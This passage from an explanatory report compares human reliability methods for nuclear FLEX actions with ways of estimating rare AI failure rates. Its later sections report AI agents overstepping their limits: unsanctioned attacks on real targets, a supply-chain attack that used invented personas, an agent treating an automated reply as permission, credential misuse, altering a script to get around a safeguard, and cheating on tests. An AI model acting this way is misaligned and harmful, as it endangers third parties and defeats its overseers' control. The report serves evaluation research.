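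IDHEAS-ECA itself seems to give training much less influence. For load shedding, Subject B selected a long procedure, poor lighting and infrequent training, with training rated at level 5, and got an HEP of 0.0022. If the procedure contributes a base HEP of 0.001 and lighting has a weight of 2, the weight for training must be about 1.2. More frequent training would then lower the HEP only from 0.0022 to 0.0020. Better training may well have made real crews more reliable, but it explains little of why the analysts' HEPs are low.

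The method probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. An expert on the panel who imagined people joining cables in wind and rain could write down 0.3 directly. An analyst who starts from Subject C's base HEP of 0.002 needs a combined weight of 80 to reach the panel's average of 0.16. The weights for time pressure, poor lighting and infrequent training are about 3, 2 and 1.2, which combine to only 4.2. The analyst could instead choose more severe ratings for the base factors, but the analysts who rated how rarely crews transport or connect the generator all chose the mildest level.

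The German plant data that the panel received suggest some of the 2019 HEPs are too low. Workers at those plants made errors in about 2% of rare tasks under normal conditions, while the analysts used 0.1% for rarely performed work. The German error rate for connecting one type of cable was 3%, which lies between the panel's and the analysts' estimates for the generator. The comparison is rough, because later checks might have caught some of the German errors before they caused harm.

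Exchanging the scenarios would separate the causes better. If the 2019 analysts applied IDHEAS-ECA to the panel's flood and still got HEPs below 0.01, the method would explain most of the difference. The scenario would explain most of it if the panel's experts assessed the case with the tagged breakers and lowered their estimates to a few in a thousand.

The low HEPs also assume that the equipment is robust and easy to operate. Cooper and Franklin caution that recent trouble with starting and running FLEX equipment could invalidate this assumption. In the owners' groups' revised data, a portable diesel generator fails to start about 4% of the time. This is seven times the rate at which Subject C expected the crew to fail at connecting and starting it. If the generator does not start, the crew has to find out why, but none of the analysts selected a failure of understanding for that task.

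### Criticism and revision

Stetkar sent the NRC 98 pages of comments in October 2020. He praised the overview of the method but strongly objected to guidance that he thought would lead analysts to overlook problems. For example, the February 2020 version treated a failure of decisionmaking as negligible if a procedure directed the response without uncertainty. An analyst who followed this guidance would ignore Subject B's concern about the ELAP decision.

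Another passage let analysts assume that minimum staffing was adequate and therefore had no effect on the HEP. Stetkar pointed out that in some real fires, supervisors had too few people for all the jobs and had to choose which ones to staff. He also wanted analysts to describe everything happening at the plant, including injured workers who need help, even if the PRA does not model it.

Stetkar did not ask for a formal reply, but the 2022 version differs on several of these points. The NRC removed the staffing example and the statement about negligible decisionmaking failures, and clarified that the available time begins when operators notice the cue, not when the accident starts. Stetkar had warned that ignoring the delay before the cue would make HEPs too low, especially for severe accident actions that begin late. It is not certain that his comments prompted these changes.

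The NRC kept the five ways to fail, although Stetkar considered them a significant simplification of the 68 detailed ones in the general methodology behind IDHEAS-ECA. He feared that analysts working at such a high level would notice only the obvious problems.

The NRC also kept its advice not to select a condition that the three base factors already cover. Stetkar thought this conflicted with treating the 20 factors as separate effects. In the 2022 version, the NRC defends the advice with the example of a procedure that offers several strategies, where the analyst should count the choice between them as task complexity and not also record that the procedure requires judgement.

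This example matches a disagreement at the workshop over the decision to use a FLEX pump. Subject D selected the choice between strategies, which contributed about 0.012 to the HEP. Subject E selected only the need for judgement and got 0.0017. Under the 2022 guidance, both should select the choice between strategies if they agree that the procedure offers one, and Subject E's HEP would rise about sevenfold.

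Stetkar also asked how to combine several conditions that belong to the same factor. In his example, heat, poor lighting and noise have weights of 1.5, 2 and 1.1. Adding the weights gives 4.6, but adding only their increases above 1 to a baseline of 1, as the formula does for different factors, gives 2.6. The first method nearly doubles the HEP for somebody working in all three conditions, which could easily occur together beside a running generator at night.

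His most serious criticism was that the February 2020 version gave only average values for the base HEPs and weights, with no ranges. He called this "a fundamental technical deficiency" and wanted the NRC to delay the final report until it supplied the missing information. The workshop did not evaluate uncertainty either. A PRA analyst who used its HEP of 0.0011 for declaring an ELAP would have no published range for it, only another analyst's estimate of 0.14.

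The NRC later paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate parts of the method's technical basis. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe one part of this work, a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on estimating the time required and the time available. Four HRA experts from the NRC and two PRA experts from industry took part, and two more people from industry contributed by email. The organisers asked for good practices and pitfalls rather than numbers, so the workshop could not confirm any of the weights. It was also not fully independent, since two of the method's three authors oversaw the project for the NRC.

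Time estimates deserved attention because they can greatly affect the HEP. In the workshop's feedwater scenario, the FLEX pump starts 158 minutes after the reactor trips, and the analysts assumed that the deadline came later. If the deadline were 158 minutes and half of all crews took longer than that, the HEP for starting the pump would be at least 0.5, even if every shift manager made the right decision.

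## Simulations of whether crews finish in time

The analysts at the NRC's 2019 workshop did not consistently estimate how often a crew would finish too late. Lateness can easily matter more than mistakes, because the core will still melt if a crew makes no mistakes but finishes too late.

To estimate the probability that a crew finishes too late, an analyst needs to know the time required to complete the action and the time available before the action stops being useful. Both vary, because crews work at different speeds and accidents develop at different rates. The crew fails when the time required exceeds the time available.

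### Where the times come from

Engineers usually calculate the time available with thermal-hydraulic models, which simulate how water, steam and heat move through the plant. According to *An Approach to Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2022), analysts get the time required mainly by interviewing instructors and operators. Some also walk through the job with a stopwatch, as IRSN's analysts did. For FLEX, American plants can also use the exercises in which they validated their strategies.

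Validation times can be too long for a PRA. Cooper and Franklin point out that plants designed FLEX for events that affect the whole site, so a recorded time may include work for several reactors, whereas most PRAs cover only one. Validation times can also be too short, because the crews had just been trained. Suppose a plant records three hours for connecting generators at two reactors, one after the other. One reactor may need only an hour and a half, but a crew that last practised two years ago might take 50% longer, or two and a quarter hours. The two errors partly cancel in this example, but an analyst can't assume they always will.

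The deadline may be wrong too. Cooper and Franklin note that plants validated FLEX against different success criteria from those in a PRA, which usually concern core damage or another serious consequence. Analysts may also lack a thermal-hydraulic calculation for the accident in question. If a feedwater pump runs for an hour and then fails, that hour of cooling gives the crew more time than if the pump had never started, and analysts need the calculation to know how much more.

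### A worked example

Suppose a crew has four hours to connect a generator and needs 2.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 0.75 hours. The deadline is two standard deviations above the average, so if the time required is normally distributed, the crew finishes late about 2% of the time.

If the time available also varies, the analyst combines the two standard deviations by adding their squares and taking the square root. With a standard deviation of 0.5 hours for the time available, the combined standard deviation is √(0.75² + 0.5²), or about 0.9 hours. The average margin is still 1.5 hours, but that is now 1.66 standard deviations. The table shows this result and the effects of other changes.

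| Assumption | Chance of finishing late |
|---|---|
| Exactly 4 hours available, 2.5 ± 0.75 hours required | 2% |
| Same, but the time required follows a lognormal distribution | 4% |
| Time available also varies (4 ± 0.5 hours) | 5% |
| Same, but the two times have a correlation of −0.5 | 8% |
| Exactly 4 hours available, degraded conditions double the time required and its spread (5 ± 1.5 hours) | 75% |

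The lognormal distribution has a longer tail of slow crews, which is plausible because a job can overrun by hours but can't finish hours early. The negative correlation represents accidents in which the same damage slows the crew and shortens the time available.

These refinements matter much less than the conditions in which the crew works. Doubling the time required is not an extreme assumption, since one check at Fukushima Daiichi that should have taken ten minutes took more than an hour.

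### How PRIMERA-HRA works

Idaho National Laboratory developed PRIMERA-HRA to estimate together how likely crews are to make mistakes and to finish late. The method runs in EMRALD, the laboratory's software for risk models in which events unfold over time. Park, Boring and Ulrich describe the method in four steps.

First, the analyst collects the procedures, the PRA model and information about the crew's working conditions, and sets out the accident on a timeline. Second, the analyst breaks each procedure into "task units", such as reading a gauge or operating a control. The analyst gives every task unit a range of possible times, and also gives it an error probability if a mistake there would make the whole action fail.

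The times come from GOMS-HRA, a method for which the laboratory timed operators in its full-scope control-room simulator. The analyst takes the basic error probabilities from HuREX, a framework for collecting data from nuclear plant simulators, and adjusts them with SPAR-H's factors. Neither source seems well suited to a worker joining cables outdoors.

In the third step, the analyst builds the model in EMRALD, including equipment failures. Finally, the program simulates the accident many times, drawing new times and outcomes in each run. The analyst tallies how often an action failed through a mistake and how often it took longer than its time window, which counts as certain failure.

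Park and colleagues tried the method on an ELAP. In their scenario, the control room goes dark, and the operators have no flashlights or working indicators for 15 minutes. They then diagnose the accident and declare an ELAP. Plant operators go out to shed loads but overlook a couple of steps, realise this when they report back, and go back to finish. Meanwhile, subcontractors bring the generator from its garage and spend 2 hours and 20 minutes clearing debris on the way.

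The table gives the results of 100,000 runs. The last column shows the range of HEPs from the NRC's workshop, which Park and colleagues took from a draft of its report.

| Action | Time window | Failure through a mistake | Failure through lateness | Workshop HEPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare ELAP | 1 hour | 0.0046 | 0.0056 | 0.0011 to 0.11 |
| Shed loads | 1.5 hours | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
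| Deploy and connect generator | 6 hours | 0.074 | 0.0047 | 0.0013 to 0.012 |

If all these failures are independent, the crew fails at at least one of the actions about 16% of the time. Lateness accounts for more than half of the failures to declare an ELAP but only a small part of the failures to deploy the generator.

Park and colleagues' HEP for load shedding is 11 times the workshop's highest, and their HEP for the generator is six times the highest. They describe their HEPs as similar to the workshop's or a little higher, which understates the difference for these two actions. The simulation may not be the reason for the difference, because they rated the crew's training as low for both actions, and low training raises an HEP much more in SPAR-H than it seems to in IDHEAS-ECA.

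They also say that existing HRA had never specifically considered lateness, but IDHEAS-ECA already adds the chance of running out of time to the chance of a mistake. PRIMERA-HRA contributes a way to calculate the chance of running out of time from the steps of the job. It also treats recovery more realistically than the Korean calculation for a portable generator, in which noticing a mistake simply reduced the HEP. In PRIMERA-HRA, the operators need a cue to notice the missed steps, and going back to correct them takes time.

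However, the SPAR-H ratings appear to stay the same throughout the accident. All three actions are rated as having "extra" time, which lowers the error rate, even though debris may use up much of that time. A crew that has fallen behind and is hurrying would therefore make mistakes no more often than one with hours to spare. Park's (2025) dissertation on the method, *An Approach to Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis and Its Data Collection Framework*, describes a later module for using performance shaping factors in dynamic models.

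### How much depends on assumed times

An earlier Idaho model gave far worse results. In 2021, Park and colleagues simulated a crew that had to deploy a generator and a pump, then use the pump to refill a water tank. The strategy succeeded in only 29.8% of 100,000 runs. The crew ran out of time in 57,461 runs and made mistakes that ended about 12,300 others.

Declaring an ELAP, clearing debris and deploying the generator took 195 minutes on average, and the crew had 240. An analyst who compared only these two numbers would have judged the plan feasible, but the generator was late in 19% of the runs. This is a good reason to consider the whole range of times.

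But the researchers had no data on that range. They set every standard deviation at half the average, and the results depend heavily on this choice. With their figures for the generator, a normal distribution gives a 25% chance of finishing late, but this would fall to about 9% if the standard deviations were a quarter of the averages. The simulation's figure of 19% is probably lower than 25% partly because each run counts only one cause of failure.

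The effect is strongest for the water tank job, which caused the most late finishes. The crew waits an average of 20 hours before starting it, so under the rule the wait has a standard deviation of ten hours. The wait and the work together average 1,265 minutes, and the deadline is 1,320. With a normal distribution, the job has a 46% chance of being late. In the simulation, it was late in 46% of the 55,737 runs that either succeeded or ended because this job was late. For this action, an analyst could therefore have calculated the result of the 100,000 runs by hand from the assumed spread. If the wait had a standard deviation of one hour, the chance of being late would be about 21%.

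The deadline matters just as much. The generator was deployed late in 19% of runs in the 2021 model, about forty times as often as in the 2022 model (0.47%). The scenarios differ in several ways, but one important difference is that the crew had four hours in the 2021 model and six in the 2022 model. In the simple calculation with the 2021 times, extending the window to six hours cuts the chance of lateness from 25% to about 0.7%.

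Idaho researchers have since collected better data on control-room work. *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024) analyses the task times of 20 students and 20 professional operators, each working alone on a simplified simulator. In one emergency procedure, the professionals' average times for the five kinds of task ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 seconds. None of the 13 statistical distributions the researchers tested fitted the times for three of those kinds, but they used a normal distribution for them anyway.

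They had no comparable measurements for work outside the control room, so they assumed all of those times. In the simulation, deploying mobile equipment takes 2.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 50 minutes and a maximum of 250 minutes. The road is clear 50% of the time, damaged 30%, which adds 30 minutes, and blocked by debris 20%, which adds an hour. Even the slowest deployment on the worst road therefore takes 310 minutes, leaving 50 minutes of the six-hour window for everything else. At Fukushima Daiichi, workers needed about 17 and a half hours to connect a generator truck.

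The new data shortened the simulated times for all three actions, with the smallest change for the generator. Park and colleagues conclude that this gives more confidence that the procedures would work. They also acknowledge that the times may be short because the simulator is simple, which weakens that conclusion. Saving a few seconds on each control-room task is also weak evidence about a job that is mostly 2.5 hours of outdoor work.

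### Phoenix and the links between actions

Phoenix, an HRA method from the University of California, Los Angeles, focuses on how one part of an accident affects another. Mosleh and Cheng (2026), in *UCLA and J-NRA Collaboration Phoenix Project 2025*, write that its current version was developed to support the Japanese nuclear regulator's PRA work. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2025), in *Application of Phoenix Human Reliability Analysis Methodology to Model External Operation*, applied it to FLEX. In their case study, an earthquake cuts all AC power, and the crew tries to bring in mobile power supply vehicles while also trying to restore power by conventional means. They calculated HEPs for securing the vehicles and assessed the recovery as a whole, including the effect of impassable roads.

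A Phoenix model has several layers, which *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) explains in more detail. An event sequence diagram sets out the actions in order, and a tree for each action identifies the tasks the crew must complete. Fault trees show how each task could fail through missing information, a wrong decision or a wrong action. At the bottom, a Bayesian belief network links these failures to performance-influencing factors. The network is a set of variables connected by probabilities, so learning about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. The analyst calculates the HEPs by working up from the network through the trees.

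The network updates the HEP for one task according to the outcome of another. In the earlier invented example of mild and severe floods, each task has an average HEP of 0.14. If the crew fails at the first task, the probability that the flood is severe rises from 0.2 to 0.71, and the HEP for the second task rises to 0.37. If the crew succeeds, the second HEP falls to 0.10. With THERP or SPAR-H, the analyst would usually choose a level of dependence and adjust the second HEP by formula. In Phoenix, the adjustment follows from a stated cause, which a reviewer can dispute.

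Cheng and colleagues' 2026 case study gave a similar result. They considered operators who open steam relief valves by hand after a loss of AC power, which takes about 128 turns of a valve. When they allowed for dependence, success at following the procedure lowered the HEP for operating the valves.

One failure can also change the conditions for the next task, for example by increasing stress or using up time. In the earlier example with exactly four hours available, a crew that first spends 45 minutes trying and failing to restart a diesel generator has 3.25 hours left for a job that takes 2.5 hours on average. Its chance of finishing late rises from 2% to 16%.

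The network still requires estimates of how often roads are blocked and how much a blocked road raises the chance of failure. Seismologists and civil engineers can help with the first, but the lack of FLEX data that limits every other method also limits estimates of the second. In the valve study, Cheng and colleagues assumed that the operators were trained and proficient, the room was at its normal temperature and nothing was in the way.

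### Queues, delays and better inputs

Simulation is most useful when the same people are needed for several jobs at once. Suppose one team has to connect generators at two reactors, both within four hours. Each connection takes 1.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45 hours. An analyst who considered each reactor separately would find almost no chance of lateness. But the team has to finish at the first reactor before starting at the second, so the second generator is connected after three hours on average and is late about 6% of the time. If a blocked gate delays the team by an hour at the start, the first generator is still almost certain to be connected in time, but the chance that the second is late rises to 50%.

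An analyst can do this calculation by hand for two jobs, but not easily for a site where a dozen teams share vehicles, radios and roads. The Canadian method avoids the problem by assuming that the reactor under study always receives its equipment last. A simulation can replace that assumption with a schedule and show which shortage causes the most delay. Knowing this may help a plant even if the simulation's probabilities are poor, because hiring a second team might help at both reactors whatever the exact times are. The published Idaho models make limited use of this. In the 2022 scenario, for example, plant operators shed the loads and subcontractors bring the generator, so the two jobs do not compete for workers.

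Running a simulation more times doesn't make up for weak inputs. With 100,000 runs, the 2022 model's probability of a late generator has a narrow 95% interval, roughly 0.0043 to 0.0051. This interval covers only the statistical error from the limited number of runs. It doesn't account for the possibility that clearing debris takes five hours or that the subcontractors never arrive.

But times are much easier to collect than error rates. Ten drills are far too few to estimate a low HEP, but they provide ten measured times. In the worked example, if the standard deviation is known to be 0.75 hours, ten drills would determine the average time to within about half an hour. With four hours available, the chance of finishing late would then lie between about 0.4% and 8%. The plant would have to time ordinary crews, not freshly trained ones, and hold some of the drills at night and in bad weather.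 The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution beyond the slowest drill time, and no drill will include the debris and radiation of a real accident.

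## AI failure probabilities in situations tests do not reach

A nuclear plant may hold one scored drill every few years, but the developer of an AI system can run thousands of tests in a day. The developer can also repeat exactly the same situation as often as it likes, which no plant can do with a crew. Evaluators of AI systems can therefore collect far more data than human reliability analysts can, but the situations that matter most may be missing from their tests.

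Tests can miss a failure because it is too rare to show up in a few thousand tests, or because it happens only in circumstances unlike any of those tested. Researchers have made some progress with rare failures, but they still depend heavily on judgement for unfamiliar circumstances.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a very simple version of the problem. They tried to estimate how often each of three tiny language models would predict a particular next token (a word or part of one) when given random input of a specified type, such as English words or pieces of computer code. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. Their estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, in which simple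 counting would nearly always give zero.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects the count for the oversampling. Another fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and extrapolates into its tail. Both did better than simple counting, and importance sampling tended to do better than extrapolation. But importance sampling is likely to fail if the search finds no input that produces the token, while extrapolation does not need such an input.

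Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities before scoring them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities for a real failure. They propose a scoring rule that avoids this adjustment and lets evaluators decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it might estimate a one-in-a-million event as six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

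The new method mostly did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An evaluator therefore has to know how the estimate will be used before choosing a method, much as a PRA analyst does before giving an action no credit. These experiments also used small models.

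### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude models and behaviour closer to real misuse. They used the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model nearly always refuses might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this fraction the query's elicitation probability. Because each test produces a number instead of only a pass or a fail, a thousand passed tests can give much more information than a thousand successful drills.

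The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute than sampling answers repeatedly. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

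To make a forecast, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line and extend it. Written in terms of probabilities, the line is:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

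Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and C and k come from the fitted line.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. At 10,000 queries it is about 2.67, which gives a probability of 1 in 460. At 100,000 it is about 1.78, or 1 in 60. But if the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be only 1 in 340. Jones and colleagues fit ten points instead of two, but they warn that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set.

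Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the highest elicitation probability, the reported share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these two figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, had an average error factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

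Jones and colleagues also tested whether a developer's standing instructions could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no instruction in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 0.5. They acknowledge that a model that picks power-seeking answers to these questions might not seek power in open-ended work.

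They tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set. They say deployed models process billions of queries a day, so forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude. They expect this to work, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive. Even tiny probabilities add up over many queries. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 39%.

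### When deployment differs from the tests

Wu and Hilton's probabilities apply only to the type of input they specify, and Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They need this assumption because their fitted line describes how much worse the worst query becomes as the number of queries of the same kind grows. Queries of a different kind would have their own line, and the evaluation set contains no data for fitting it.

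Developers can make the assumption more realistic by building their tests from past usage or a small public trial, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But users find new uses for a model, and attackers adapt their queries to it. A flood at a nuclear plant is no more likely to happen in the conditions the crew handles worst, whereas somebody who discovers a model's weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

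Suppose a model passes every test, the tests represent 99.9% of its use, and experts judge the failure probability in the other 0.1% to be between 0.01 and 0.5. To show how much the untested cases can matter, the table bounds the failure probability on tested inputs with the 3/n rule, then adds the contribution from the experts' estimate for the untested cases.

| Tests without a failure | Bound on tested inputs | Total if experts say 0.01 | Total if experts say 0.5 |
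|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00031 | 0.00080 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00004 | 0.00053 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.000013 | 0.00050 |

With 10,000 tests, the judged part accounts for about 3% of the lower total but more than 60% of the higher one. Running a hundred times as many tests reduces the higher total by less than half. Ten tests of the missing situation could reduce it by almost as much as 90,000 more of the usual kind. If the system passed all ten, the upper bound on its failure probability in that situation would be about 0.26, and the higher total would fall to 0.00056.

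The 0.1% share of use that is unlike the tests is also a judgement. If the share is 1%, the higher total with 10,000 tests is 0.0053 instead of 0.0008. Monitoring how people use the model can improve the estimate of this share after release, but the developer has to guess it when deciding whether to release the model.

### Expert models of AI risk

Several groups have tried to make such judgements more systematic. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted nuclear-style methods in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors search for hazards aspect by aspect and trace the steps by which each could lead to harm. They follow a workbook and document their reasoning and uncertainty as they go.

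Breaking a path to harm into steps makes it easier to see where two assessors disagree, but a long chain also magnifies their disagreement. If a path has four steps, and one assessor's probability for each step is three times the other's, their probabilities for the whole path differ by a factor of 81. A nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has the same problem with human actions, but it can combine those estimates with measured failure rates for pumps and generators. Someone assessing an AI system may have no measured rate for any of the steps.

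SaferAI, a non-profit, has built quantitative models of cybercrime that estimate how much AI adds to the harm human attackers cause, not the probability that an AI system itself misbehaves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first models the risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The modellers then estimate how the risk factors change with an AI system's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They connect the factors in a Bayesian network and sample from it repeatedly to get a range for the total risk. A companion report, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

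SaferAI obtained estimates from both language models and people and compared them. Language models are attractive because a risk model may need many estimates, all of which may need revising when a better AI system appears. But language models learn from what experts have written, so agreement between language models and experts is weak evidence that either is right. Averaging a thousand answers from one language model reduces random variation but leaves any shared bias in place, so it is not equivalent to asking a thousand experts.

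*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on experts because many of the risks have no precedent. It cites the NRC's use of elicitation as a success, although the FLEX panel is a less encouraging example.

The paper's stronger argument is that dividing an attack into steps can reveal a bottleneck that attackers rarely get past without AI, such as navigating a large codebase. Evaluators can then design a test for that step and eventually replace the experts' estimate with a measurement.

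### What AISI observed

Evaluators have also begun to observe serious misbehaviour often enough to count it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to break into simulated networks. Agents are models that use tools to work through a task by themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

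Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. But this figure combines seven models that behaved very differently. One affected run involved GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, so the other nine must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
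| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

The intervals are too narrow because the runs, like the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, were not independent. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

The test conditions also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks. OpenAI reports that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

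On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from simulations that put no live systems at risk. It tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The classifiers were again off. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

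GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have said no, so the 29.2% could be too high where somebody reads the model's questions. It could also be too low where the model has no way to ask.

### One model, several failure rates

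OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models the other way round. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, GPT-6 Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get around a safeguard.

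AISI had also measured how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests, meaning that they take a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The table shows these results together. The Codex rates assume that both models had 54,218 tasks and that no task received more than one flag.

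| Test | What evaluators counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Attempts to cheat | 12.6% | None given |
| AISI's July exercise | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% | Not tested |
| AISI's September simulation | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex simulation | Serious misbehaviour | 0.13% | 0.06% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rates differ by a factor of nearly 100, partly because the evaluators counted different things, but the situations also differ greatly. In most coding tasks, attacking someone would probably do little to help a model complete the task, while in a hard hacking exercise with the filters off, an attack is both useful and possible. The two results therefore don't contradict each other. GPT-6 Astra could behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary work and worse when it has a difficult target and an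 opportunity to cheat.

An analyst therefore cannot use just one of these rates as the model's failure probability. A PRA would need a rate for each kind of situation and an estimate of how often each occurs. If 1 task in 1,000 resembled AISI's simulation and the rest resembled the Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's overall failure rate would be about 0.09%, and nearly a third of the failures would come from the tasks resembling the simulation.

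It is easy to choose the wrong denominator when estimating how often an AI fails. After Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in a first pass and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The useful denominator is therefore the number of runs with that fault, and dividing by the millions of transcripts reviewed would understate the risk when the fault is present.

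### Why a new model needs a new estimate

HRA analysts can still use a 1983 handbook because people's basic abilities have changed little since then, but AI models change much faster. In AISI's September simulation, the rate rose from zero to 6.3% and then to 29.2% across three OpenAI models. An analyst who had predicted GPT-6 Astra's behaviour from GPT-5.5's clean record would have been badly wrong.

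The same applies to what models can do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no intentional way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

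Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%, but only under the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models: nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the people who built the test, and presumably understood it best, had wrongly predicted the result less than a year earlier. Experts estimating how a future model will behave in an untested situation have even less evidence.

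Long tasks also make new estimates expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 300 failure-free runs needed to bound a failure probability at 0.01 would cost about $50,000, and 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million. A large developer can afford this, whereas a nuclear plant would need decades of drills. But the developer may have to pay for new runs with every new model, and each kind of situation needs its own set.

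### Ratings in words

Developers often describe these risks in words. For example, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Evidence can support such a comparison. In the Codex simulation, the ratio of 34 flags to 73 is 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70 if the flags are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

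But a comparison does not provide the probability that a risk model needs. A halved failure rate could be 0.05% or 10%, depending on the original rate. The comparison also applies only to the settings tested, and the ranking reversed in AISI's simulation. Readers who need a number will have to assign one by judgment, as HORAAM's developers did when they converted "undoubtedly" into 0.0001.

A safety case is more demanding. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Because the argument applies to a specified context, a reader can tell when it no longer holds. It can also rely on factors other than the model's behaviour. If an agent has no internet connection, its developer does not need to know precisely how often it would attack a public software project, but does need to know how reliable the isolation is.

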